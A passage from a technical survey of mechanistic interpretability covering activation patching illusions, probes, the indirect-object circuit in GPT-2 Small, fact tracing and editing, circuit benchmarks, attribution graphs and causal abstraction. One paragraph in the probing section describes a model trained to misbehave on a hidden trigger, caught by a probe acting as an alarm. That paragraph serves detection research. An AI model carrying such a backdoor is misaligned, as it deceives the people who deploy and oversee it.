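For $x = 1$, a source input of 5, and a direction that combines the first two units equally, the patch turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is exactly the output for the source input, even though the patch leaves the third unit, which carries the signal, unchanged. The patch picks up the difference between the inputs from the first unit and changes the output through the second.

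MLPs have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues trained directions to change which name GPT-2 Small predicts, using information about the order of the names:

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
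|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the ignored part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual stream direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction activates a normally dormant pathway.

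Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to the copying network's third unit, which carries the signal. After they remove the ignored part of that direction, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5 and keeps only 20% of its effect, so a genuine direction would fail the test.

This figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test can't distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, where rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions'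 roles.

Wu and colleagues say that changing 4.2% of GPT-2 Small's answers amounts to finding nothing, whereas Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of 46.7% matters because several such components together could change the answer. But both groups found that the MLP contributes little information about name order. The best evidence for this is the first row of the table. If the direction carried a signal that the model normally uses, replacing the whole activation should also have had an effect, unless another part of the MLP cancels it.

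Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on factual recall, in which each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so almost any direction that can produce the desired answer would pass. A learned direction needs to be tested on new examples and compared with patching the whole component.

### Decoding information and using it

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information related to the property, but later layers may not use that information. In the copying network, a probe could predict the input perfectly from the first unit, even though changing that unit never affects the output.

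A probe may also rely on something that is only correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. A powerful enough probe can succeed by fitting arbitrary patterns, so researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. If a probe reaches 95% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on random ones, its accuracy is weak evidence of how the model represents the property.

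To test use, researchers have to intervene. Amnesic probing removes the probe's direction $w$ from the activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

If the model's performance falls, it may have been using the property, but the same direction could also contain other information. If performance stays the same, the model may have a second copy of the information or another route to the answer. Patching along the probe's direction instead tests whether changing the property's value changes the output as expected. The subspace illusion can affect this test too.

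Causal tests matter little if the aim is only to detect something. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. A simple probe separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on the ranking measure that Gong and colleagues used. The probe's builders had fitted it only to contrasting answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe could serve as an alarm even if the model never used the direction that the probe measured.

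## Routes that have been traced: names, facts and two-step questions

Researchers have used patching and ablation to follow a few computations from the prompt to the prediction. The best-studied cases are choosing the right name to complete a sentence, recalling a fact, and answering a question that needs two facts in a row.

### Choosing between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they call indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

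A simple method solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The researchers found 26 attention heads, out of the model's 144, that together do roughly this:

| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | The token before this one was "John" |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | "John" has appeared before, and where |
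| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | The same |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Last token | Second "John" | A signal that steers attention away from "John" |
| Name movers (3) | Last token | "Mary" | A higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers (2) | Last token | "Mary" | A lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers (8) | Last token | Varies | A higher score for "Mary", mainly if the name movers are missing |

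The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here "John". The circuit contains all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads affect the keys of the induction heads, the induction heads affect the values of the S-inhibition heads, and the S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers.

The second "John" mainly passes the position of the first "John" to the last token. The researchers replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences that had the first "John" in a different place. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. The heads therefore pass on the location of the name the model should avoid, and the name movers read the other name directly from its own token.

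Name movers also copy names in general. When the researchers passed the vectors of various names through a name mover's OV matrix, the original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

#### How much the circuit leaves out

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference was still about 3.10, or 87% of the original. They left all the MLPs running in this test. Removing every MLP after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit depends on parts that their account doesn't explain.

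The 87% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26 heads did. The smaller circuit's weakness appeared only when the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model, which harmed the circuit's performance much more. The 26-head circuit passed most tests of this kind, but an automated search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit's score and the model's, so GPT-2 Small must have other ways to find the name.

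The researchers discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Of the eight heads that took over, four had already behaved much like name movers. Two had copied both names equally, one had favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

The main groups of heads have held up well, and researchers still use the task to test new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study mistakes. GPT-2 Small answers 79.7% of the paper's prompts correctly, well below the 99.3% figure, perhaps because ranking the right name above every other token is harder than ranking it above one other name.

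### Recalling a fact

Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model has to supply "Seattle" from its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where this happens in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with a noisy run instead of an altered prompt. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gave the right answer. Then, at one token and one layer, they replaced the vector with the one from a normal run.

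The indirect effect of the restored vector $h$ is the probability it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noisy, } h \text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had strong effects in the top layers, which was expected so close to the prediction, but the effect at the subject was a new finding.

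At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers then restored vectors while keeping the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their noisy values. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring those from higher layers still did. This suggests that the MLPs in between turn a representation of the name into information about the thing named.

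Later studies broadly support the two sites but not always the role of the MLPs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both sites in four models, though the site at the subject was weaker in the models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more than MLPs at the subject's last token.

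#### From the subject to the last token

Causal tracing shows where information is, but not when it moves. To find out when, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They blocked the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens by setting those attention scores to minus infinity in several neighbouring layers, then measured how much the answer's probability fell. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

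Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last token before the information about the subject does, whichever comes first in the sentence.

By the time information moves from the subject to the last token, the subject's vector already contains a lot of information about the subject. The researchers decoded this vector with the logit lens and counted how many of the top 50 tokens, ignoring common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose with depth to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's token embeddings. In layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the vector for "Iron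 Man" decoded to tokens including "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". By zeroing parts of the layers, the researchers found that early MLPs supply most of this information, a process they call enrichment.

The causal mask helps explain why the model prepares so many facts at once. The vector at "Music" can't depend on "is owned by", because those words come later. If the model looks up the owner at "Music", it must do the same lookup whether the words that follow are about the owner, the founder or the headquarters.

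The model selects the fact at the last token, whose vector already represents the relation. Attention heads in the upper layers use that vector to extract the matching fact from the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues saw this extraction in about 70% of predictions. The heads' weights often linked subjects to their attributes, so the MLPs are not the only place where facts are stored.

#### Several routes to one fact

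Enrichment followed by extraction is only part of how models recall facts. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found several independent mechanisms that each raise the right answer's score, and their combined effect makes it the highest. The fact traces that Shone and Dunlap published in November 2026 also suggest that facts reach the output through several readable paths.

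Models can combine two routes to recall facts that change over time. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied prompts where a stated year determines the right answer. In one route, the year affects the vector at the subject's last token, and later heads read the answer from there. In the other, the last token of the prompt attends to the year directly, and MLPs at that token turn it into a preference for the right answer. The four models used both routes on most prompts, and the routes' contributions added up.

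Information can also take several routes through the layers at a single name. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed Merkel's vectors through only some of the layers and gave the skipped layers vectors from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

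| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer where processing of the name can stop | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Routes that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different route that also works | 80% | 83% |
| Average layer where the alternative route ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

No single layer was enough for most facts, and the final vector at the name wasn't always enough either. In Llama, when the researchers kept only that vector and passed it to all higher layers, the model lost the answer in 44.5% of cases, because later tokens also needed information from the name at lower layers. The search tried only some combinations of layers, so it probably missed routes. But Hochman and colleagues note that the model may not use the alternative routes in a normal run.

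### Where editing a fact works

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to develop a method for changing facts, called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token. The value $v_*$ is an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, which the software finds by optimisation. The edited matrix is

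$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ records how neuron activations vary together in ordinary text, and including it keeps the outputs for other keys as close as possible to what they were. In a test on 10,000 statements, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time.

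*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested 652 facts in GPT-J and found that edits did not work best at the layers where causal tracing located the fact. They should have if tracing finds where a model stores a fact. At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

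One reason for caution is that ROME's success varied little between layers. On average, it achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship between tracing results and editing success when they tried other editing methods, measures of success or models. Tracing did help predict success when they changed the task to resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to restore the true answer. Even then, the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

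An edit can succeed without changing the stored fact, because a strong new vector at the subject can outweigh what other layers write there. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits this explanation. GPT-2 XL normally completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" first becomes the logit lens's top prediction at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17 to change the answer to "Germany", "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. The model probably did not retrieve the new birthplace the way it had retrieved the old one.

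Hochman and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on their finding that recall takes several steps. An edit may work at any step the model needs, whether or not the fact is stored there. Under either explanation, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

### Questions that need two facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then find his spouse, Yoko Ono. The prompt doesn't name Lennon, so the model can start the second step only after a layer has produced a representation of him. If that happens too late in the stack, the earlier layers that could have found "Yoko Ono" can't use the result unless the model first outputs "John Lennon".

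*Hopping Too Late* (2024) tested this explanation by "back-patching". The researchers took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer of the same token, and let the model continue from there, so that the lower layers could process it again. For up to 66% of the questions a model had answered wrongly, at least one such insertion produced the right answer.

They tried this at the end of the first description ("the performer of *Imagine*") and at the last token of the prompt. In the Llama models, it worked more often at the last token, which suggests that the second step fails more often than the first. In Llama 2 13B, the most useful vectors for the last token came from the upper layers, as one would expect if the first step's answer had arrived late.

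The 66% figure includes every question for which at least one of the tested combinations of layers worked. It shows that many of the models had the necessary knowledge, but not that one fixed change to the architecture would correct two thirds of their errors.

The alternative routes in Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the model can sometimes still use a name that arrives late. It normally finishes processing a name by about layer 5, but for most facts it can also do so in later layers, up to layer 14 on average. These experiments used names that were in the prompt, so the model may process a name it has worked out internally differently.

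#### Whether models take both steps

A model can answer correctly without looking up both facts if it has learned a direct association between *Imagine* and Yoko Ono. Wang, Chen and colleagues found in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* that models sometimes rely on such shortcuts and fail to recall the facts they need. Strengthening recall improved the models' reasoning.

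There is good evidence that models take an intermediate step to answer some questions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined questions that give a city and ask for the capital of its state. They found small sets of neurons that represent the step from the city to the state, and altering those neurons' activations changed the answer.

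Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a 2026 model from Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That result covers problem-solving in general, so it doesn't show how often the model still fails on two-step questions, or whether late lookup causes those failures.

Even a single fact can be hard to retrieve directly. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Some failures on two-step questions may therefore be ordinary recall failures that would have happened even if the model had found the first answer early.

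### Shared patterns and narrow prompts

In all these tasks, the model does much of its computation at the last token of a name or description and later moves the result to the end of the prompt. The last token is a natural place for this because, under the causal mask, it is the first token that can attend to the whole name. Several routes also commonly contribute to the same answer, which is why removing one component often has so little effect.

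But the researchers found these routes with very uniform prompts. For the names task, Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates. When they inserted a sentence that repeated the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 Small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead had no such effect. This weakness is consistent with the circuit, which relies on finding the repeated name. However, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account didn't cover.

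The fact-recall studies mostly used short statements that the model already completed correctly, so they provide little evidence about how recall goes wrong. Rewording a statement can also change the result. In GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. These are a few hand-picked examples, but if such shifts are common, a clear peak in the average over 1,000 facts is weak evidence of where the model processes any one of them.

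## Circuits, attribution graphs and causal abstraction: simpler causal models of a network

The rule "find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other" is a three-step causal model for completing a sentence. GPT-2 Small computes hundreds of thousands of activations to complete the same sentence. The rule can stand for the network on this task if changing one of its steps has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

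Researchers look for simpler causal models of a network in several ways. A circuit keeps only a few of the network's own parts. To build an attribution graph, researchers replace the MLPs with parts that are easier to interpret and trace a single prompt through them. In causal abstraction, they start from a proposed algorithm and test whether the network follows it.

### Circuits as subgraphs

A transformer's heads and MLPs form a graph, with a connection wherever an earlier component can affect a later one through the residual stream. A circuit is a small part of this graph that accounts for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues found the circuit for the names task largely by hand, which took a lot of work for one task in one small model.

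In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a method called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC works backwards from the output, one connection at a time, replacing each connection's value with the value from an altered prompt. If the model's predictions shift by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the connection out of the circuit. Otherwise it restores the connection. One test used sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 32. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

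Searching for a circuit by removing connections one at a time works badly when a model has backup components. If components A and B can each do the job alone, the search discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

#### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit $C$ within a whole model $M$. Let $F(X)$ be the model's score on a task when only the components in $X$ run normally and all others output their averages.

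- **Faithfulness.** The circuit alone scores about the same as the model, so $|F(C) - F(M)|$ is small.
- **Completeness.** The two still match after researchers remove the same components from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small.
- **Minimality.** For every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some subset $K$ whose removal makes $v$ matter, so that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

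Suppose a model scores 1 if A or B is running and 0 otherwise, and a third component, D, does nothing for the task:

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No: without A, the circuit scores 0 and the model 1 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes: B matters once A is gone |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No: D never matters |

All three circuits would pass a test of faithfulness alone. A completeness test reveals the missing backup, but nobody can run it fully on a large circuit. The names circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to search for the subsets most likely to fail the test.

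A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers ablate, or switch off, the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly small changes in the ablation method could greatly change the score. A circuit that scores 87% when researchers replace the other components' outputs with their averages may score quite differently when they use outputs from another prompt instead.

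The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods under common conditions on four tasks and five models. It measures faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is the score with every component switched off. If the model scores 4, the circuit 5 and the empty circuit 0, faithfulness is 125%. This circuit performs the task better than the model, perhaps because it leaves out heads that lower the right answer's score, but it is a worse description of the model than one at 100%. MIB therefore reports two results, one that rewards high performance and one that rewards closeness to 100%. It averages both over circuits of many sizes, so a method can't do well by choosing one convenient size.

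The best circuits came from gradient-based attribution methods and from methods that learn by training which connections to keep.

#### Circuits that recur and circuits that differ

Passing these tests doesn't show that the same circuit operates on every example of a task, or that it differs from the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) call these properties consistency and specificity in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They tested both in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the names task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and easy and hard sets of school science questions.

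They scored every component on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% for each example. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole heads and MLPs as the units and once with individual MLP neurons.

To measure specificity, they set a task's circuit to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on that task. They then subtracted the average drop on the same task when they removed each of the other five tasks' circuits instead. A difference near zero means that a task's own circuit is no more important to it than the others are. They used two scoring methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves total attribution from layer to layer.

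| | Heads and MLPs | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points of accuracy | 0.7 (EAP-IG), 5.4 (RelP) | 29.4 (EAP-IG), 26.8 (RelP) |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent. Using average outputs instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

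Part of this pattern follows from the size of the units. A circuit containing a tenth of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components has about 23, and over nine in ten components in the Gemma circuits found with EAP-IG were MLPs. The model has only 26 MLPs, so any two such circuits must share most of their MLPs. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the tasks share an algorithm, though the result still matters because whole heads and MLPs are the usual units in circuit research.

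Earlier studies had often interpreted overlap that way. One found that two related tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their heads. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLPs and three heads. One head acted as an attention sink, attending mainly to the beginning marker, and the other two attended to relevant tokens in every task. These shared components may do general work that the model needs for almost any task.

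Addition was an exception, since removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For each of the other tasks, removing the components found only in its circuit harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. A circuit may also be consistent without being important. The Boolean logic circuit had many recurring components, but removing it did little more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and type.

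A circuit of heads and MLPs can reflect the scoring method used to find it more than the task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

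Li and Subramani repeated the tests in Gemma 2 2B with finer units, using features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite activations as a few active features. These circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit might be better described as a set of components that varies with the input. If so, one fixed diagram per task would be the wrong goal.

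### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes one prompt, so it doesn't assume that every example of a task uses the same parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It has five steps:

1. **Replace the MLPs.** The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the MLPs using features of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and to all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
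2. **Fix the attention patterns.** They record the attention patterns and normalisation divisors on the chosen prompt and hold them constant.
3. **Add the errors.** The imitation is imperfect, so they record the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as an error term.
4. **Compute the connections.** With the patterns fixed, each active feature has a linear effect on the input of every later one.
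5. **Prune the graph.** They keep the features and connections with the most influence on the output, then group related features by hand.

In symbols, the MLP output at layer $\ell$ becomes

$$m_\ell = \sum_{k \leq \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a_k + e_\ell$$

where $a_k$ contains the activations of the features that read from layer $k$, and $e_\ell$ is the error. The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

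$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $w_{s \to t}$ is a virtual weight, the sum over all direct routes from $s$ to $t$, including those through attention heads. If $s$ has an activation of 3 and the virtual weight is 0.5, $s$ contributes 1.5 to the input of $t$. The graph includes only features active on the prompt, which excludes most interference weights.

#### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the published graph, features for "Dallas" activate a group of features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital city. Both groups contribute to features that raise the score of "Austin".

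The graph also connects the "Dallas" features directly to the "Austin" features, so the model uses both this shortcut and the intermediate step through Texas on the same prompt.

The local replacement model automatically matches the original on this prompt because the error terms make up any difference, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. To test the graph, the researchers added or removed feature directions in the original model's activations, then ran the later layers on the result. Suppressing a group of features generally weakened the groups that it fed into according to the graph.

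In the best test, the researchers replaced one intermediate result with another by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". The remaining steps evidently work for different places, which supports the view that the model uses a general step from place to capital rather than a memorised link to Austin.

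The researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly for places that were not US states. They suggest that these features fit the prompt's usual mechanism less naturally. Strong interventions also risk producing the unnatural activations that Grant and colleagues described.

#### What the graphs leave out

The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are mostly successes, and they said that even those cover only a small part of what the model does. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

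The error terms are one reason. Without them, the largest replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same top token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. An error term has connections leading out of it but none leading in, because nobody knows what produced it. Suppose 80% of the input to each feature comes from other features and the rest comes from error terms. On a route with three such steps, only about half of the last feature's input traces back to the prompt's tokens ($0.8^3 = 0.51$).

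The graph also omits inactive features. If one feature prevents another from activating, the second doesn't appear, even though its inactivity may determine the answer.

Attribution graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain how those patterns form. On a multiple-choice question, the graph may show that the answer "B" came from the letter B in the prompt, but not why the heads attended to B instead of A or C. Finding the right option is the hard part of the task, and it lies entirely in the attention pattern.

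Kamath and colleagues' later method, which they tested on "Aunt Sally", supplies some of this information. It adds something like a second graph, in which pairs of features cause each attention score. This makes the account larger, because with 100 active features at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 pairs per head for a single attention score, though usually only a few contribute much.

Another response is to avoid training a replacement. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the model's own MLP neurons, which reproduce the MLP outputs exactly. Cammarata criticises the usual approach for studying a newly trained second model instead of the original. But in Li and Subramani's tests, the neurons in a circuit changed greatly from one example to the next, so an exact graph of one prompt may still be of little use for understanding another.

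### Causal abstraction

Researchers have to infer the algorithm from an attribution graph. In Anthropic's graph for 36 + 59, for example, one path computed the approximate size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. A researcher who tested only the carrying method taught in school would have missed this. Causal abstraction instead starts with a proposed algorithm and checks it against the network.

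*Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, compares a neural network to the weather or an economy, where huge numbers of small variables interact. A forecaster can describe a storm without tracking every molecule. In the theory, such a high-level description is correct about causes when intervening on one of its variables has the same result as the matching intervention on the low-level variables.

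#### An addition example

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $A$, $B$ and $C$. A researcher hypothesizes that it first computes $S = A + B$ and then outputs $S + C$, and that a particular set of activations contains $S$.

To test this, the researcher runs the network on a base input, $1 + 2 + 3$, and a source input, $5 + 7 + 9$, then reruns the base input with the chosen activations replaced by those from the source. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm is used to predict the exact output in advance. In the algorithm, replacing $S = 3$ with $S = 12$ changes the output from 6 to $12 + 3 = 15$, so the network should also output 15.

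Other contents would give other answers:

| Contents of the swapped activations | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 |
| $A$ only | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 |
| $B$ only | 1 + 7 + 3 = 11 |
| $C$ only | 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 |
| $A + B$ | 12 + 3 = 15 |
| $B + C$ | 1 + 16 = 17 |
| The final answer | 21 |

The researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

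An output of 15 doesn't prove that the network has added $A$ and $B$ by this point. If the activations contain the two numbers separately, replacing both also gives 15. For example, replacing the embeddings of the first two numbers would give 15, but this is the same as changing the prompt. To check for this, the researcher can look for a smaller part of the activations that, when replaced, changes $A$ alone and gives 10. They can also compare sources such as $5 + 7$ and $4 + 8$. If the relevant activations represent only the sum, they should be the same for both.

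In a decoder-only transformer, the causal mask rules out some mappings in advance. For the prompt "1 + 2 + 3 =", no vector at "2" can contain $B + C$, because $C$ comes later in the prompt.

#### Learned rotations

The simplest version of the theory assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable. That fails if the network spreads a variable across neurons that also represent something else. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations

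$$h = (S + C,\; S - C)$$

and the output is the first neuron. For the base input, $h = (6, 0)$, and for the source, $h = (21, 3)$. Swapping the first neuron gives 21 and swapping the second gives 6, so neither neuron matches $S$.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, first rotates the activations. Here the right choice is

$$z = \left(\frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = (\sqrt{2}\,S,\; \sqrt{2}\,C)$$

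The first rotated coordinate now depends only on $S$. Swapping it gives $z = (12\sqrt{2},\, 3\sqrt{2})$, and reversing the rotation gives $h = (15, 9)$. The output is 15, as predicted.

In general, with $R$ as the rotation matrix and $P$ as a matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero,

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top \big(P R\, h_{\text{source}} + (I - P) R\, h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

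The researcher chooses $k$ and keeps the network's weights frozen. Training adjusts only $R$, so that the output after each swap matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. (In practice the software allows any orthogonal matrix, which includes reflections like the one in this example.)

MIB also compares methods for finding variables. Distributed alignment search did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons. The search has an advantage because it trains on the algorithm's predictions, while autoencoders train without any information about which variable the researcher wants.

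#### When every algorithm fits

A rotation can only recover variables that the network represents along straight directions, and the theory itself doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, provided that:

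- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- every layer has some activation vector that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Under these conditions, the activations at a layer identify the whole input, so a complicated enough mapping can work like a lookup table. If a swap should produce 15 under the algorithm, the mapping converts the swapped values into some activation vector that makes the network output 15. The test succeeds whether the algorithm computes $(A + B) + C$ or $A + (B + C)$, so it doesn't show which one the network uses.

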